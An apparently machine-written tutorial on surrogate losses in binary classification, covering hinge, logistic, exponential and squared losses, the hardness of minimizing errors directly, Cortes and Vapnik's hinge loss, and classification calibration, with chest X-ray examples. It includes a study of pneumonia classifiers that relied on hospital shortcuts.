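# Surrogate losses in machine learning: what training objectives were meant to do

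## What a training loss is and how it differs from the error rate

A training loss is the quantity that a machine-learning algorithm minimizes when it fits a model to examples. In classification, where a model sorts inputs into categories, people usually judge the model by its error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. Cross-entropy and hinge loss, two of the most common training losses, are surrogate losses, meaning that an algorithm minimizes them in place of a target loss (here the number of errors) that is hard to minimize directly. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, notes that machine learning "usually acts indirectly" in this way.

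A surrogate loss might state mathematically what the user wants, or it might only make the optimization work and have no bearing on anyone's goals. Telling these two possibilities apart requires a few definitions.

### Scores, margins and risk

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each image is an input, x, and its label, y, is +1 if the patient has pneumonia and -1 if not. A binary classifier computes a real number from the image, called the score f(x), and predicts pneumonia if the score is positive. Scores of 4 and 0.1 therefore give the same prediction, though 4 indicates more confidence.

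The margin is the label times the score, m = y · f(x). A score of 2 for a sick patient has margin 2, and the same score for a healthy patient has margin -2. So a positive margin means the prediction is right, and a larger one means the score is further on the correct side of zero.

A loss assigns a number to each margin. The average of these numbers over the training examples is the empirical risk, which an algorithm can compute. Their expected value over the whole population is the risk, which the algorithm can only estimate. The risk matters more because the hospital will use the software on new patients. For the loss that simply counts errors, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) defines the risk as the probability that the sign of the score differs from the label.

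Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when the image doesn't determine the diagnosis. Write η(x) for the probability that a patient with image x has pneumonia. If η(x) = 0.7, the answer "pneumonia" is wrong 30% of the time and "healthy" 70%. The Bayes classifier always picks the more probable class, so it errs with probability min(η(x), 1 - η(x)) on each input, and no rule has a lower error rate. Another classifier's excess risk is the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the Bayes classifier. Bartlett and colleagues trace this excess to three sources: the training sample is finite, the model can represent only some functions, and the algorithm minimizes a surrogate instead of the error count.

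### Five losses compared

In terms of the margin m, the losses are:

- zero-one loss: 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 - m)
- logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(-m))
- exponential loss: e^(-m)
- squared loss: (1 - m)²

The error rate is the average zero-one loss. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers popular before deep networks, minimize hinge loss. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, minimizes exponential loss. Squared loss is usually written (y - f(x))², which equals (1 - y f(x))² because y is always +1 or -1.

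| Loss | m = -1 | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Squared | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

*Logistic regression and surrogate loss functions* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) shows that logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes. The derivation converts the score f(x) into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e^(-f(x))). Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is -ln p for a sick patient and -ln(1 - p) for a healthy one. Substituting for p gives ln(1 + e^(-f(x))) for the sick patient and ln(1 + e^(f(x))) for the healthy one. Both equal the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(-m)), because m is f(x) for a sick patient and -f(x) for a healthy one.

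Cesa-Bianchi takes logarithms to base 2, which multiplies the logistic row by about 1.44 and raises its value at m = 0 to exactly 1. With that scaling, all four surrogates lie on or above the zero-one loss at every margin. So if the average hinge loss on a set of images is 0.05, for example, the classifier is wrong on at most 5% of them.

The converse fails, because a classifier can make few errors and still have a high surrogate loss. Take two classifiers and three patients. Classifier A has margins 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so it makes no errors. Classifier B has margins 3, 3 and -0.1, so it makes one. The average hinge loss is 0.90 for A and 0.37 for B; the average logistic loss is 0.64 for A and 0.28 for B. An algorithm that minimizes either loss would choose B, despite its error. Squared loss favors A (0.81 against 3.07), but only because it penalizes B's two correct predictions for having margins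 far above 1. The last column of the table shows the same effect, with a margin of 2 given the same loss as a margin of 0. *Training a Classifier*, a set of lecture notes by Grosse, gives a more extreme case, with labels of 0 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss. Predicting 9 for a positive example gives a loss of 32, while predicting 0, which is wrong, gives a loss of one half.

### Why gradient descent cannot use the error count

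Most modern models learn by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how fast the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, moved slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The algorithm then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

For example, a model with a single parameter w and score w · x might be trained on one example, with x = 2 and y = +1. If w starts at -0.5, the score is -1, which has the wrong sign. Increasing w to -0.49 changes the score to -0.98, which is still wrong. The zero-one loss is 1 at both values and its derivative is 0, so gradient descent never moves w from -0.5.

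Under the same nudge, the hinge loss falls from 2 to 1.98. Its derivative with respect to w is -2, so the surrogate gives gradient descent a direction while the answer is still wrong. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, shows that this derivative is -y · x wherever the margin is below 1. With a step size of 0.1, w goes to -0.3, then -0.1, then 0.1, where the answer becomes right. Descent continues for two more steps, to w = 0.5, because the loss reaches zero only when the margin reaches 1.

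Frank (2025) states in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that descent methods that rely on derivatives cannot minimize the error count on a training set, because a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 has derivative zero wherever it has a derivative. Algorithms instead minimize a surrogate and, after training, use the sign of the score to classify. The derivative of the error count is zero because the sample is finite. Across a population whose inputs vary smoothly, the error rate usually does change smoothly with the parameters, but an algorithm has only the sample to work with.

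Some methods don't need this gradient. Grosse mentions one from reinforcement learning that can minimize zero-one loss directly, though far less efficiently. The difficulty isn't limited to gradient descent, since finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

A slope can also be too small to help. Grosse turns the score into a probability p, as above, and applies half the squared error to p. For a sick patient with a score of -5, p is about 0.0067, which is confidently wrong, but the derivative with respect to the score is only about -0.0066, so the example hardly affects training. With cross-entropy the derivative is p - 1, or about -0.99, some 150 times larger. Grosse acknowledges that whether a forecast of 0.00001 is really much worse than one of 0.01 depends on the situation, and that the two are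 essentially equivalent for someone who cares only about errors. Cross-entropy separates them because optimization works better that way.

### What users want, what they measure, what they minimize and what they get

The word "objective" can refer to four things: what a user wants, such as correct diagnoses that lead to better treatment; the measure used to judge the system, such as the error rate on a test set; the training loss; and what the trained model ends up doing, including which features of an image its answers depend on.

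Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have drawn a similar distinction in three parts, which MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* reports as the wish, the design and the behavior. The design is the objective function that the network optimizes. This scheme has no separate category for the measure, but classification needs one because the measure can differ from both the wish and the loss.

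Pneumonia screening shows how a trained model can fall short of what people wanted from it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks with cross-entropy on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They judged the networks by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

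In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by institution alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Networks could identify the institution from the image for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either source. To test whether this affected diagnosis, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two institutions. A roughly tenfold imbalance improved performance on X-rays from those institutions but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUC figures are imprecise, but the results of this comparison are hard to explain unless the networks were using the institution as a clue.

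This problem is not specific to cross-entropy. The institution does predict pneumonia in the pooled data, so using it can also reduce the number of errors. The same problem could therefore arise with an algorithm that was able to minimize zero-one loss directly.

A loss and a measure can rank models differently even when everyone agrees on the measure. During training, developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, and later choose one by its performance on held-out examples. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that choosing by cross-entropy may miss the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Classifiers A and B above show the same mismatch, since one has the lower cross-entropy and the other has the higher accuracy.

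In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks with cross-entropy to recognize five chest conditions in PadChest, a public collection of X-rays, and tested them with parts of the images hidden. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs. When the researchers trained and tested networks on images with a rectangle around the lungs removed, the AUC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray.

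Some of this is medically legitimate, since an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies partly outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can show beyond a tight mask. The pattern also did not appear in every dataset. For glaucoma in photographs of the eye, removing the medically relevant region brought the AUC close to chance. Still, nobody could have inferred the PadChest result from the training loss or the test score. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting such shortcuts, cites classifiers that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Drains treat that condition, so such a classifier works best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

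A model can score well on one measure and still do poorly on others. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review from October 2026, notes that AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its stated probabilities are accurate or whether using it improves decisions.

### Four views of what the loss is for

*Supervised Learning* (2020) dates efficient learning theory to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, which aimed to predict labels accurately and used the zero-one loss, which counts errors. Learning algorithms later replaced that loss for tractability, and many alternatives followed. The paper criticizes works that propose new losses for seldom giving any other reason for the change. There are other reasons, and they lead to four views of what a training loss is for.

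1. The loss is a computable substitute for counting errors, and it is a good one if making it small also makes the errors few.
2. The loss is a way to obtain honest probabilities, which is what a proper scoring rule such as log loss rewards, and the user decides separately how to act on them.
3. The loss ought to carry the real costs of mistakes, so that a missed pneumonia weighs more than a false alarm if it does more harm.
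4. The loss is only a means of training, to be chosen by results, and it states no goal.

Hinge loss is better suited to choosing a diagnosis than to estimating its probability. Cesa-Bianchi shows that the score with the lowest expected hinge loss is +1 whenever pneumonia is the more probable diagnosis, so the score is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Under logistic loss, the best score is ln(η/(1 - η)), where η is the probability of pneumonia, so we can recover the probability from the score.

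Theorems and experiments can address much of the disagreement. The first view depends on whether minimizing a surrogate still minimizes errors when the model can represent only some functions. The basic guarantee of Bartlett and colleagues compares a classifier with the best of all possible functions, and no real model can represent them all. It also matters whether the choice of loss changes what a large network learns. If several losses lead to much the same network, the fourth view looks stronger, and choosing carefully between probabilities and costs during training matters less than the second and third views imply.

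Even if a loss is a perfect substitute for the error count, the error count may not be what users care about. If a missed pneumonia is ten times as bad as a false alarm, for example, a count that weights them equally is the wrong measure. The problem is harder for language models, because they first learn to predict text with cross-entropy, and few users want predicted text for its own sake. In each case, evidence about what a loss does should be kept separate from evidence about what its designers meant it to do. The best source for their intentions is what they wrote when they proposed the loss.

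## First view: the loss is a computable substitute for counting errors

On the first view, a classifier should make as few errors as possible, and a training loss matters only because it helps an algorithm do so. Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio (2000) write in *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* that for classification "one should minimize" the misclassification loss, but that people use other losses in practice because this minimization is intractable. Lin (2001) reasons in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* that since researchers evaluate classifiers by counting errors, it is natural to train them to minimize that count.

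On this view, a hospital can train a diagnostic classifier with hinge loss as long as making the average hinge loss small leads to few wrong diagnoses. Hinge loss doesn't have to describe what the hospital wants, so the hospital needn't decide whether a margin of 0.5 deserves a loss of 0.5. The view rests on two mathematical claims: that minimizing the error count directly is computationally infeasible, and that minimizing the surrogate leads to roughly the same classifier.

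### Why the fewest errors are hard to find

The error count has a zero derivative, which rules out gradient descent but not every other method. The stronger evidence for this view comes from complexity theory, and most of it concerns halfspaces, a simple kind of classifier.

A halfspace computes a weighted sum of an input's features and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Its boundary is a straight line for two features and a plane or higher-dimensional equivalent for more. All inputs on the same side of the boundary get the same output.

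A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP includes a great many scheduling, routing and packing problems that have resisted fast solution for decades, and most computer scientists believe that the hardest of them have none. (An NP-complete problem is one that is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.)

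Finding a halfspace that classifies every training example correctly is easy when one exists. When none exists, the problem is harder because the algorithm must choose which examples to misclassify. Brute-force search works with a handful of features, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

Even coming close to the fewest errors can be computationally hard. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2009) review the results in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. Amaldi and Kann proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee 261/262, or about 99.6%, of the largest possible number of correct answers. Ben-David, Eiron and Long lowered the fraction to 415/418, or about 99.3%, and Bshouty and Burroughs lowered it to 84/85, or about 98.8%. These results did not rule out an efficient algorithm that always achieved, say, 95% of the best, but in 2006 two teams lowered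 the fraction to just over one half.

Feldman and colleagues then proved a stronger result using monomials. A monomial is a rule made up of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, such as "fever, and cough, and no recent surgery". Every monomial is a halfspace. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 for fever, cough and recent surgery and 0 otherwise, the example rule is satisfied exactly when x₁ + x₂ - x₃ is at least 2.

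They prove that for any constant ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that classifies a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even when some monomial classifies a fraction 1 - ε correctly. With ε = 0.01, a short list of symptoms might fit 99% of the patients, and finding any halfspace that fits 51% would still be NP-hard. Reaching half is trivial, because one can always give the more common answer. The problem is hard even though the algorithm may return any halfspace, and there are far more halfspaces than monomials.

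The proof turns Label Cover, a known NP-hard problem, into a set of training examples. The task in Label Cover is to label the nodes of a network so that as many connections as possible have compatible labels at their ends. Feldman and colleagues construct the examples so that a good labeling corresponds to a simple rule that fits nearly all of them. They also closely match the statistics of the positive and negative examples up to the fourth moments (averages of products of up to four features). A halfspace that spreads its weight evenly over many features therefore gets almost the same distribution of scores on both classes and does no better than chance. A halfspace that beats chance has to put heavy weight on a few features, and those features can be used to find a partly successful labeling. An algorithm that could find such a halfspace quickly would therefore also make headway on Label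 Cover.

This result supports the first view but also creates a problem for it. It applies to every fast algorithm whose output is a halfspace, including a support vector machine that works on the raw features. Hinge loss replaces the hard problem of minimizing the error count with an easier one, and unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, the resulting halfspace will be barely better than guessing on some data. A surrogate can be a good substitute only if the data are easier than the worst case or the model is more expressive than a halfspace.

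Halfspaces may well be easier to learn on real data. Feldman and colleagues note that fast algorithms can learn them when the wrong labels occur at random instead of where they do the most damage. Assumptions about the inputs also help. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, allow arbitrary labels but assume that the features follow independent bell curves. Their algorithm finds a halfspace whose error rate is within ε of the best, and for any fixed ε its running time is a power of the number of features. But the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the exponent.

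This algorithm is a clear example of the first view, because it uses logistic loss only to narrow the search and chooses the final halfspace by counting errors. It first fits a polynomial to the data by minimizing logistic loss plus two penalty terms. It then finds the few directions in which the polynomial changes appreciably, discards the polynomial, and searches the halfspaces that depend only on those directions for the one with the fewest errors on fresh examples. An earlier algorithm used squared loss for the first step and needed polynomials of degree about 1/ε⁴. Logistic loss reduces the degree to about 1/ε² because its slope is bounded. Tikhonov and Vasilyan remark that a smoothed hinge loss would also fit their analysis.

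There is probably not much room for improvement. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) cites a 2023 proof about bell-curve inputs. The proof shows that, if a certain cryptographic problem is hard, no fast algorithm can match the best halfspace to within a tolerance that shrinks even slightly faster than 1/√(log d), where d is the number of features.

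### How Cortes and Vapnik arrived at hinge loss

The first support vector machines, introduced in 1992, required a boundary with no training errors. Among such boundaries, the method chose the one furthest from the nearest examples. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) extended the method to data that no boundary separates perfectly, and they wrote down their reasoning step by step.

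They begin with a wish to separate the training set "with a minimal number of errors". Each example i gets a slack ξᵢ, a number that is at least zero and measures how far the example falls short of a margin of 1. The classifier must satisfy

yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 - ξᵢ,

where w holds the weights and b sets the threshold. The smallest slack that satisfies this condition is max(0, 1 - m), which is exactly the hinge loss of an example with margin m.

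Cortes and Vapnik then penalize the sum of the slacks after raising each one to a power σ:

ξ₁^σ + ξ₂^σ + ... + ξₙ^σ.

When σ is close to zero, this sum is close to the number of examples with positive slack, because any positive number raised to a tiny power is about 1, while zero stays zero. For three examples with slacks of 0, 0.5 and 2, the sum with σ = 0.01 is 0 + 0.993 + 1.007, or almost exactly 2. With σ = 1, it is 2.5.

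According to a note at the end of the paper, an "error" in this count is any example with positive slack. An example with a margin of 0.5 counts as an error even though it is classified correctly. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the smallest achievable count equals the smallest achievable number of misclassified examples, because multiplying w and b by a large enough number raises every positive margin above 1.

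The full objective adds a term that keeps the weights small:

½ w · w + C · F(ξ₁^σ + ... + ξₙ^σ),

where C sets the relative importance of the two parts and F is an increasing convex function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This rules out local valleys, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. With a large C and a small σ, Cortes and Vapnik point out, the solution makes the fewest training errors and separates the remaining examples by the widest possible margin.

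They then abandon this objective because, they write, minimizing the number of errors is in general NP-complete. They set σ to 1 "to avoid NP-completeness of our problem" and describe 1 as the smallest value for which the problem has a unique solution. Below 1, the penalty ξ^σ is not convex, because it rises steeply with the first bit of slack and more slowly after that. At σ = 1 the penalty is a straight line, and standard methods find the best solution efficiently.

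The textbook version, which uses the plain sum of slacks (F(u) = u), appears only in the appendix. The main text squares the sum to keep the formulas simple, and so do the experiments. The designers were willing to vary the loss for convenience, which is a reason not to read too much into its exact shape. They still measured performance by the raw error, the percentage of handwritten digits that the machine misread.

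The designers' own account of hinge loss closely fits the first view. They aim to minimize the number of errors, explain what makes this difficult, and change one exponent to get around the difficulty. Exponential loss has a similar history. Lin traces it to a 1998 paper by Schapire and Singer, who motivated it as an upper bound on the number of errors. Logistic loss, by contrast, comes from the statistical practice of fitting probabilities and has its own justification.

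### Why an upper bound was not enough

Replacing σ = 0.01 with σ = 1 makes the problem solvable but also changes it. For some years, the usual defense of surrogates such as hinge loss was that they are upper bounds on the zero-one loss.

Lin objects that minimizing an upper bound is quite different from minimizing the original function, especially when the bound is loose. The defense is also of little help with noisy data. If the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, errs on 20% of patients, the average hinge loss can't fall below 0.2, and a bound that large can't distinguish an excellent classifier from a mediocre one. Lin prefers to use the Bayes classifier's error rate as the benchmark.

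A learning method is consistent if its error rate approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the number of training examples grows. In 2000, Evgeniou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether support vector machines were consistent, and warned that the total slack can be very different from the number of errors. Zhang observed in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (2004) that the literature had mainly regarded convex surrogates as a "computational heuristic". The surrogates worked well in practice, but nobody had a general explanation of why.

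Several people justified this substitution at about the same time. Lin proved that if a loss is lower at every positive margin than at the corresponding negative one, and its slope at zero exists and isn't zero, then any score that minimizes the expected loss over the whole population has the same sign as the Bayes classifier's answer. Zhang, who credits earlier work by Breiman and parallel work by Lugosi and Vayatis, bounded how far the error rate can be from the best possible when the surrogate risk is nearly minimal. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, proved that support vector machines and several related methods are consistent for every classification task. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe published the most general version of the theory in 2006.

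### Classification calibration

Bartlett and colleagues consider one input at a time. Take all the patients whose X-rays look exactly like x, and suppose that a fraction η of them have pneumonia. The classifier has to give them all the same score, a. If φ is the surrogate loss, their average loss is

C(a) = η · φ(a) + (1 - η) · φ(-a),

because the margin is a for the sick patients and -a for the healthy ones. This is the conditional risk. Let H(η) be its lowest possible value over all scores. Let H⁻(η) be its lowest value when the score must have the wrong sign or be zero, where "wrong" means opposite to the Bayes classifier's answer.

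A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than 1/2. This means that giving the less probable answer always leads to a higher expected surrogate loss than the minimum possible. The definition excludes η = 1/2 because both answers are then equally good.

For exponential loss, φ(m) = e^(-m), with η = 0.7, the conditional risk is 0.7e^(-a) + 0.3e^a. Setting its derivative to zero gives a = ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42, which is positive, so the prediction is "pneumonia". The risk at that score is H = 2√(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.917. If the score can't be positive, the best choice is 0, where the risk is H⁻ = 1. The gap between H⁻ and H is therefore about 0.083. The same calculation gives a positive gap for every η except 1/2, so exponential loss is classification-calibrated.

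Convex losses can be checked much more quickly. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its derivative there is negative. Hinge, logistic, exponential and squared loss all meet this condition. Hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, but the condition applies only at zero.

A kink at zero does harm, as one of their examples shows. Let the loss be e^(-2m) for margins up to zero and e^(-m) for positive margins. This loss is convex, decreases as the margin grows, and never falls below the zero-one loss, but its slope jumps from -2 to -1 at zero. With η = 0.6, raising the score slightly from 0 lowers the loss of the sick patients at a rate of 0.6 × 1 and raises that of the healthy ones at a rate of 0.4 × 2. The increase is larger, so the best score is exactly 0. By symmetry, the best score is also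 0 when η = 0.4. An algorithm that minimized this loss perfectly, with unlimited data, would give patients with a 40% chance of pneumonia the same score as patients with a 60% chance. The example supports Lin's complaint, because the loss is an upper bound on the error count and minimizing it still doesn't lead to the right answers.

Calibration and convexity are separate properties. Bartlett and colleagues also examine the sigmoid loss, 1 - tanh(km) for a positive constant k, which is a smooth version of the zero-one step. It is classification-calibrated but not convex, so an algorithm that minimizes it can get stuck before reaching the lowest value. The convex loss with a kink at zero is easy to minimize, but minimizing it can produce the wrong classifier. Under the first view, a surrogate loss needs both properties.

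### From excess loss to excess errors

No algorithm minimizes a surrogate perfectly, so we also need to know what happens when one comes close. Bartlett and colleagues address this with a function they call the ψ-transform.

If a fraction η of patients with a given X-ray have pneumonia, the wrong answer raises the error rate on those patients by θ = |2η - 1|. With η = 0.7, the error rate goes from 30% to 70%, so θ is 0.4. The gap H⁻ - H is the least that the same wrong answer adds to the surrogate risk. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is simply this gap written as a function of θ:

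ψ(θ) = φ(0) - H((1 + θ)/2).

For other losses, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the gap. The theorem then says that for every classifier and every population,

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate risk,

where each excess is measured from the lowest value that any function could achieve.

The proof starts with the classifier's excess error rate, which is the sum of |2η(x) - 1| over the inputs where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier, weighted by how often each input occurs. On each of those inputs the score has the wrong sign, so the conditional risk exceeds its minimum by at least H⁻ - H, which is at least ψ(|2η(x) - 1|). On all other inputs, the conditional risk is at or above its minimum. The population average of ψ, counted as zero on those other inputs, is therefore no greater than the excess surrogate risk. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, ψ of the excess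 error rate is no larger than that average, which proves the bound.

For exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 - √(1 - θ²), and ψ(0.4) is the 0.083 found above. For hinge loss, with η = 0.7 and a score a between -1 and 1, the conditional risk is 0.7(1 - a) + 0.3(1 + a), or 1 - 0.4a. Its minimum is 0.6, at a = 1. If the score can't be positive, the minimum is 1, at a = 0. The gap is 0.4, the same as the increase in the error rate. The two are equal for every η, so ψ(θ) = θ, and the excess error rate is never more than the excess hinge risk.

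The table gives the same quantities for four losses at η = 0.7, except in the last column, which shows the largest excess error rate that the bound permits on any population when the excess surrogate risk is 0.01. Logistic loss uses natural logarithms.

| Loss | Best score | Lowest risk, H | Lowest wrong-sign risk, H⁻ | Gap | Excess errors permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.400 | 1% |
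| Squared | 0.4 | 0.840 | 1 | 0.160 | 10% |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.083 | 14.1% |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 14.1% |

These guarantees are the best possible without further assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for any excess error rate θ, there is a population and a classifier with that excess error rate whose excess surrogate risk is as close to ψ(θ) as we like. They also prove that driving the surrogate risk to its minimum drives the error rate to its minimum for every population if and only if the loss is classification-calibrated.

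The table doesn't rank the losses, even though it seems to favor hinge loss heavily, because an excess risk of 0.01 may be easier to reach with one loss than with another. Zhang saw no practical evidence that logistic regression classified better than support vector machines or similar methods. The figures for the curved losses are also pessimistic, because they allow for populations full of near-ties, where η is close to 1/2.

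Suppose instead that every X-ray is fairly clear, with η at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. For exponential loss, each wrong answer then adds at least 0.083 to the surrogate risk for every 0.4 it adds to the error rate, so the excess error rate is at most 0.4/0.083, or about 4.8, times the excess surrogate risk. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the excess error rate is now at most 4.8% instead of 14.1%. If it is 0.001, the excess error rate is at most about 0.5% instead of 4.5%.

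Bartlett and colleagues prove a more general version of this for populations where near-ties are rare but not absent. They also find that when the loss curves everywhere, as exponential loss does, and the family of models meets certain conditions, the trained classifier's surrogate risk approaches the lowest in the family faster than the standard analysis would suggest as the sample grows.

These theorems give the first view a justification that doesn't depend on the surrogate's practical success. Tikhonov and Vasilyan cite the link between the two kinds of excess risk when they write that convex surrogates are "more than computational relaxations". The theorems still justify hinge loss only by its effect on the error rate, so the surrogate is not a goal in itself.

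### A second reason to use a surrogate

Even if a computer could instantly find the classifier with the fewest training errors, there would still be a reason to minimize a surrogate loss instead. Bartlett and colleagues write that minimizing the average of a well-behaved surrogate has a "regularizing effect", meaning that it helps prevent a model from fitting accidents of its training sample. For some very rich families of models, they can bound the error rate on new data for a classifier that minimizes the surrogate, but no such bound is possible for one that minimizes training errors.

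The VC dimension of a family of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If it is infinite, there are training sets of every size on which the family can fit any labels, including random ones. Making no training errors is then no evidence that a classifier will do well on new patients. Many classifiers may also tie at zero errors, and the error count gives no reason to choose one over another.

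Surrogates such as hinge loss depend on the size of the margins, so they can break these ties if something limits the size of the weights. Without a limit, multiplying the weights by a large enough number would bring the hinge loss of any error-free classifier to zero. When the weights are limited, a classifier can have large margins only if its boundary is far from most of the examples, and few boundaries are. Evgeniou and colleagues make this precise by bounding a measure of capacity related to the VC dimension. When the data lie within a radius R and the weights have length at most A, this measure is at most of order R²A²/γ² for hinge loss, where γ is the precision at which we distinguish values of the loss. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it stays finite even in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where the VC dimension of halfspaces is infinite.

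Cortes and Vapnik had this problem in mind from the start. Their method maps each input to a huge number of derived features, such as products of pixel values, and they warn that not every boundary that separates the training data in such a space will generalize well. On 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, they varied the number of derived features by taking products of up to seven pixels:

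| Degree of polynomial | Approximate number of features | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 33,000 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1 million | 4.4% |
| 4 | 1 billion | 4.3% |
| 7 | 10 quadrillion | 4.3% |

The test error hardly changed, even though a machine with vastly more features than examples might be expected to memorize the training set and fail on new digits. The method always uses both the loss and the limit on the weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that the combination controls overfitting.

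Cortes and Vapnik go further and recommend accepting extra training errors in some cases. They write that even when a boundary with no errors exists, a lower value of C may give better results on new data "at the expense of errors on the training set". Someone who wanted only a tractable substitute for counting training errors would have no reason to do this.

Tractability was therefore not the only motive, even for the loss whose designers cite it most openly. This qualifies the first view but does not refute it. The goal is a low error rate on new cases, and the number of training errors can be a poor proxy for that rate when the family of models is rich. A surrogate combined with a limit on the weights may be a better proxy, and it is also easier to compute.

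### The assumption that any function may be chosen

When Bartlett and colleagues relate the two kinds of excess risk, they ignore the limits of real models and assume that the algorithm may choose any measurable function, which in practice means any function at all. The definition of calibration depends on this freedom because it is based on the best score at each input separately. A halfspace can't adjust its scores one input at a time, since changing a weight to suit one patient changes the scores of others.

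The inequality still holds for a classifier from a limited family, but it may guarantee very little. The excess surrogate risk then has two parts. The first is the gap between the trained classifier and the best one in the family, which shrinks with more data and better optimization. The second is the gap between the best one in the family and the best possible function, which stays the same however long training continues. If the second part is 0.083 for exponential loss, the theorem allows an error rate 40 percentage points above that of the Bayes classifier, though the actual rate may be far lower.

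Zhang's consistency results avoid this difficulty by letting the family of models grow with the sample. With suitable kernels (formulas that compute similarities in a space of derived features), the family eventually comes close enough to the best function for any population, so the second part of the excess risk shrinks to zero along with the first.

This also explains why the guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness theorem of Feldman and colleagues. An algorithm can efficiently minimize hinge loss over halfspaces. If the best halfspace always came close to the lowest hinge risk any function could achieve on their data sets, the guarantee would ensure that the algorithm's halfspace classified nearly all the examples correctly. Their theorem rules this out unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. So on some of those data sets, every halfspace must have a hinge risk well above that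 minimum, even though one of them classifies 99% of the examples correctly.

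## Second view: the loss asks for honest probabilities and leaves costs to the user

On the second view, a model should state how probable each outcome is, the training loss should reward accurate probabilities, and the people who use the model should weigh the costs and decide what to do. Log loss directly measures success for someone who wants to know how likely each patient is to be ill, while someone who only wants few errors has no interest in it for its own sake. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, observe that the surrogate losses of classification are the primary criteria of probability estimation.

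### Losses that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a loss on a stated probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability q of pneumonia, and the true probability for patients with the same X-ray is η. The scoring rule is proper if its expected value is lowest at q = η, whatever η is. It is strictly proper if every other q has a higher expected loss, so a forecaster who exaggerates or hedges does worse on average.

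The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome: (1 - q)² for a sick patient and q² for a healthy one. Its expected value is

η(1 - q)² + (1 - η)q² = (q - η)² + η(1 - η).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q - η)² is zero only at q = η, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

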